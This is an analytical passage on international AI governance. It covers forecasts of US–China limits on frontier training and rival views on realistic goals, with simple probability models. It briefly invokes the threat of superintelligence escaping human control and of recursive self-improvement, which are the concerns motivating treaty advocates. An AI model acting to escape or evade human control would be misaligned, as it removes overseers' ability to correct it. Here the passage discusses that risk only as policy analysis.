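The 10 per cent forecast cannot be judged by whether one treaty appears, but forecasters can be tested sooner on smaller questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when a major government would restrict the release of a model. AI systems could make such testing cheap, since they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But Alexander lists conditional questions among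 the remaining challenges, and both factors in the timing formula are conditional. One is what governments would do if they became alarmed, and the other is how long they would take to agree if they began to talk.

Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that serious US–China talks on limiting training will start by the end of 2028. The analyst thinks the two governments would publish rules for their incident channel by mid-2027 with 60 per cent probability if they were heading for such talks, and 30 per cent if they were not. If the rules appear, the 20 per cent should rise:

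(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33 per cent

If they do not appear, it should fall to about 13 per cent. Another sign would be government money for verification devices, which would shorten talks. A successful exchange of tests between rival companies would be weaker evidence that mutual checks can work. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models.

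### Two overstatements rewritten

A hopeful article, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, claims that a treaty "would solve the problems of coordination and timing". There is something to this. The article has in mind a conditional treaty, whose limits apply only once serious threats appear, so governments could sign it without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. But they would still have to conclude it before that happened, and each would have to be able to check the other. A better version would be:

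If an alarm brings the United States and China into serious talks, they have about a one-in-four chance of signing limits on frontier training within three years of the alarm. The limits would help both countries hold back if each could verify that the other was complying. Without such limits, restraint would depend on national rules and companies' voluntary promises.

On the dismissive side, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw "little hope" for a US–China deal on 21 September. Four days later the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The headline was right if "deal" meant limits on AI and too gloomy if it included warnings about incidents, and readers could not tell which. As of December 2026, a more useful version would be:

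The United States and China have about a 3 per cent chance of signing limits on frontier training by the end of 2028. They have about a 60 per cent chance of using their incident channel at least once, even if only for a test, by the end of 2027. Without the channel, they could still warn each other through embassies, but probably more slowly.

The 3 per cent estimate starts from 5 per cent, the midpoint of the two-year results from the narrow curve (2 per cent) and the wide curve (8 per cent), and is reduced to account for a 40 per cent chance that no sufficient alarm comes. The 60 per cent estimate is a judgement based on how little a test message would require, set against how little the two governments have settled about the channel.

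## Competing views of realistic goals

Two advisers could both accept that the United States and China have about a 3 per cent chance of signing limits on frontier training by the end of 2028. One might conclude that governments should work on something more achievable, and the other that they should work much harder on limits. Their advice also depends on how dangerous they think frontier AI is and what they think a smaller agreement would be worth.

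### Strengthening the institutions that exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that governments should improve the bodies that already deal with AI, such as the OECD and the G7, before they create new ones. They call these bodies a weak regime complex because each mostly works alone. A new central agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' systems. Governments that see AI as a source of advantage would have to grant those powers to an organisation they do not control. With many bodies, work can continue in one while it stalls in another.

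Their main precedent is climate policy. Governments spent decades seeking a central agreement, but the effort failed at Copenhagen in 2009. They then put more weight on action by companies and local governments, with the IPCC's assessments as a common basis. Roberts and colleagues fear that AI diplomats will waste decades in the same way. The precedent is good evidence that scattered action achieves more than deadlock, but it does little to show that such action is enough, since the world is still warming.

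Roberts and colleagues suggest that the G20, which includes both the United States and China, ask the OECD to do expert work on AI, as it has on international tax. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a more ambitious plan for the G20. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact's four guardrails, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and bad actors would be kept from using AI. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose the standards. Roberts and colleagues noted that other countries were unenthusiastic about the institute because Britain set it up alone, so the G20 will be a good test of its standing.

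Matthijs Maas is also hopeful about overlapping institutions in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is too uncertain, or too inevitable, for today's choices to matter. He thinks rules should address what AI systems can do, since the underlying techniques have too many uses to ban. He also thinks separate institutions can experiment and learn from one another.

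Chesterman, reviewing the book, counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" and asks whom it refers to. Private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, and saying what "we" need does not explain why those companies would provide it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to bring their digital laws into line with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect it.

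Chesterman's own examples offer a partial reply. American export controls show that governments still control markets and chips, although one administration can drop another's rules. A shared standard can therefore change a company's conduct once a government with power over that company writes it into law. Without such a law, better coordination between the OECD and the G20 would mostly make their documents more consistent.

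### Forums open to every country

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that the UN can give a voice to developing countries that other AI initiatives leave out, and can offer voluntary frameworks to governments without the expertise to write their own. Most countries belong to neither the OECD nor the G20, and the UN's advisory body found that only the members of the G7 were party to all seven of the leading initiatives.

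Including these countries is practical as well as fair. Roberts and colleagues note that states have refused to ratify Council of Europe treaties they had no part in drafting and have pushed for a UN process instead.

The research institute Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus can pull a text down to the lowest common denominator. A simple model shows how strong the pull could be. Suppose the strictest rule each state would accept is a random number between 0 and 100, and a text can be no stricter than the least willing state allows. With n states, the expected result is

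100 / (n + 1)

That is 33 for two states, about 5 for twenty, and 0.5 for all 193 UN members. Real governments do better by trading concessions. The model also assumes a smaller group can leave out the least willing state. On frontier AI, that state may be the United States, which any serious agreement needs, so moving talks to a smaller forum would not solve the problem.

Defenders of wide participation can point to human rights, where, as Chesterman recounts, governments deliberately began with broad membership and shallow commitments, then built on them. But the two main binding treaties based on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights took effect only in 1976. A broad start also does not guarantee that anyone builds on it. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer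 than a quarter had worked with the agency on implementing it. The UN is well suited to helping governments that lack experts, but much less suited to responding to an urgent danger.

### Narrow deals between the leading powers

Two governments that distrust each other can still both want to avoid a mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about a near miss that spring. Intelligence analysts for American special operations forces used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the analysis and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

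An incident channel would not have caught that error, which was internal to one side. It could have helped an hour later, if troops had boarded the ship and China had needed to know whether the boarding was a mistake or the start of something worse. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts also see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. A wider group of countries could do similar work. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) recommends that countries start with a common list of risks and a shared system for reporting incidents, on the grounds that binding regional agreements are unlikely in the short term.

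Huxiu's commentator observes that an accident hotline deals with accidents but does not restrain the race to build more capable systems. The American trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda, and both countries can keep building such systems while promising to warn each other when one fails. Supporters can fairly reply that warnings are useful even if they don't prevent accidents. They should be more careful about claiming that a hotline leads to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after their 1963 hotline agreement, but the Cuban missile crisis had given them reasons for both, and their combined arsenals kept growing until the 1980s.

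Other countries may also dislike leaving the matter to the American and Chinese governments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts in Canada privately fear the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety and want middle powers to work together. Such a coalition would have little power to limit the leading developers, but it could ask both governments to pass on warnings that affect its members.

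### Binding limits from the start

People who fear that superintelligence could escape human control think none of these goals addresses the main danger, because somebody could still build such a system even if countries shared reports about it, agreed on how to test it and promised to announce accidents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is based on this reasoning. If developers cannot make superintelligence safe in time, the reasoning is sound, and a 3 per cent chance of limits is more a reason for alarm than for settling on an easier goal.

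Sceptics often object that nobody knows what such a treaty would contain. One advocate of a ban, writing on an online forum, replies that governments rarely know this when talks begin. Trade negotiators start by agreeing that they want more trade, then discover which industries each side insists on protecting. The advocate considers it premature to say that China or the United States would never agree, because nobody has established what either would refuse, and concessions on other subjects could change their positions. The advocate thinks negotiators need a common goal at the start, and that the Pandemic Agreement came out weak because governments wanted a treaty before agreeing what it was for.

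The argument is a good answer to people who would postpone talks until the text is ready, but it is weaker evidence that talks would succeed. The Baruch Plan failed even though the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to prevent nuclear war. They later made progress through partial agreements on testing, the spread of weapons and missile numbers. That history suggests that modest agreements can be steps towards limits, so advocates of a ban need not dismiss them. Some details of verification also have to be worked out before the talks, because some of the devices would take years to build.

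The views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the most influential people in the industry, suggest that a common goal is missing. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, though he also wants American law to require outside evaluators inside AI companies and to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Internationally, he supports the incident channel and coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls.

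Advocates of a ban would answer that nobody wins the race if nobody can control the result. Leaders who believed this would want a ban out of self-interest. The advocates' work is therefore mostly to persuade governments that the risk is real, and a better draft treaty helps only a little with that. Amodei's speed limits narrow the disagreement, because he accepts that law should slow frontier development and disagrees with the advocates about how much.

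### Waiting for the moment, with drafts ready

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks most work on international AI institutions has already failed. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* begins with incentives, arguing that the United States wants little from other countries because it can deal with most AI problems through its own laws, and that neither it nor China wants inspectors near its best models.

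His most original point is that governments will keep changing their minds about AI during years of negotiation. Diplomats might agree on terms that suit everyone today, but each government will repeatedly discover that AI matters more than it thought, or for different reasons. The EU's AI Act started as technical regulation of consumer products. When AI became famous, heads of government took over, reopened what their officials had settled and nearly abandoned the law. The same could happen to a treaty on labour or deepfakes once leaders came to see AI as a matter of national security. Faster talks would help only if they ended before governments changed their minds again.

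Leicht expects narrow deals that respond to events. His model is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need to continue it. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He wants researchers to keep short, practical proposals "in the drawer", written so that tired leaders at a crisis summit could adopt one part without the rest. He would also teach much more about AI to governments that may have to mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. In *What AI Summits Are For*, he sees a similarly limited use for summits, as places to share information and strike narrow bargains over trade and industry.

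However, the deals Leicht admires often depended on institutions that already existed. The IAEA had been inspecting nuclear sites for half a century before it monitored the Iran deal, and its guidelines gave negotiators a starting point after Chernobyl. Drafting an agreement in advance does not supply trained inspectors or tested verification devices. Leicht accepts that crisis diplomacy is dangerous without preparation. He notes that leaders at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts, and that even the Iran deal did not last.

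The remaining disagreement is about what to prepare. National testing institutes are a sensible compromise because governments can staff them now, without a treaty, and later lend the staff to any agreement that follows a crisis. The US–China incident channel fits Leicht's account fairly well because it is narrow and came out of trade talks. But it was not purely a reaction to events, since the presidents had agreed to the dialogue in May, before the July attack on Hugging Face.

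### Protection without a treaty

Some researchers would put less weight on diplomacy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for making resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to managing AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would defeat any plan that relies on keeping them in a few hands. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which leaves time to adapt. A country can take resilience measures such as securing its hospitals without the consent of foreign governments.

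This second expectation can be used against them, because organisations that change slowly will also be slow to build defences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The word "resilience" is vague enough to cover almost any spending. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". Measures such as strengthening hospitals would help little if people lost control of a superintelligent system.

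Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such a system is close. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which makes their position unusually easy to check.

Resilience and treaties can also complement each other. Suppose twenty groups could each attempt an attack with AI, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A treaty that keeps the tools from half the groups would cut this to 40 per cent, as would defences that halve each group's chance. Doing both would cut it to 22 per cent.

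The other way to avoid a treaty is for companies to limit themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This approach directly answers Chesterman's question about power, since the companies make the decisions and don't need a parliament to ratify their promise.

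AI companies also have the same temptation to cheat as states, and their competitors in China may not join an agreement. Amodei argues that good practice spreads because recruits and customers favour careful companies, but he still wants legislation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. An agreement among companies could be in place much sooner than a law and could supply the law's first draft. It would deserve more trust if outsiders could check compliance and companies faced consequences for breaking it.

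### What would prove each view wrong

Each view depends on an assumption about time, and events could count against each of them.

| View | Realistic level of ambition | Assumption about time | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen existing institutions | Sharing information and common standards | Gradual change over years is fast enough | Britain's G20 presidency ends with no standard that both the United States and China apply |
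| Forums open to all | Sharing information and loose common standards | Wide consent is worth a long wait | Most excluded countries willingly adopt rules that a small group wrote without them |
| Narrow deals between leading powers | Giving notice of incidents | A channel can work within months, before a crisis | A serious incident happens and one side gives no warning or does not answer |
| Binding limits now | Verification and binding limits | The window is short, but still long enough for talks | Developers reliably control much more capable systems without limits |
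| React with prepared drafts | Whatever a crisis allows, on one narrow danger | A first crisis leaves time to respond | A grave crisis produces no deal, or leading powers accept verified limits without one |
| Resilience | Mainly national defences, with some sharing of information | Society changes slowly enough to build defences | AI agents master open-ended research while defences fall further behind |
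| Limits among companies | Limits without a treaty | Companies can agree before outsiders catch up | A company passes a limit without safeguards and its rivals follow |

Some of these tests are riskier than others. If the G20 fails to agree on standards, governments lose a year and can try something else. If Leicht is wrong about having time after the first crisis, the evidence could be an irreversible disaster. That risk is a good reason to prepare for limits even if one doubts they will be needed. A mistaken ban would also do serious harm, such as delaying medicines by years, and this harm is easier to overlook because no one can identify the patients affected.

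### When expectations change the outcome

A forecast about a treaty can affect the people who would have to negotiate it. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to prepare for talks on limits. Preparing costs 2 and brings a gain of 10 if both prepare, but nothing if only one does. A government that puts the chance of the other preparing at p will prepare if

10p > 2

or in other words if p is above 20 per cent. If both governments believe the chance is 10 per cent, neither prepares and the talks never happen. If both believe it is 40 per cent, both prepare. Pessimists and optimists would each find their view confirmed, in otherwise identical worlds.

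Verification research may already be in this position. Governments that expect no treaty have little reason to pay for devices that are useful only under one, and a treaty is harder to reach without those devices. Chatham House may be right that cooperation on AI is "near impossible", but officials who therefore fund nothing help to keep it that way. The 3 per cent forecast has the same weakness because it reflects present preparations. Better preparations could shorten the talks and raise the chance.

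A government that would rather win the race than share the gains from an agreement will not negotiate, whatever it believes about the other side. Low expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling only where both governments would gain from an agreement and the main obstacle is that they doubt each other.

High expectations can also do damage by making useful work look like failure. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each summit with some progress, despite limited and non-binding results. Anyone who expected a treaty would see four failures, and might cut funding for the institutes that compare safety tests. Summits can also try to cover too much. Global Partners Digital (2026) found that the New Delhi summit took in so many subjects that it was difficult to build a coalition around any workable plan.

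Governments can also use modest agreements as an excuse for not doing more. A government may point to its hotline when voters ask what it has done about superintelligence. Negotiators can reduce this risk by including a next step, and a date for it, in a first agreement. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention, they also agreed to keep working towards a protocol on CFCs, which became the Montreal Protocol.

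The Manchester Compact could suffer from either mistake. Burnham has promised to defend the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, but no G20 statement can guarantee that control. If the members agree only to report serious incidents quickly and let independent experts check developers' safeguards, critics could call the agreement a failure by that standard, even though it would be more than the G20 has achieved on frontier AI so far.
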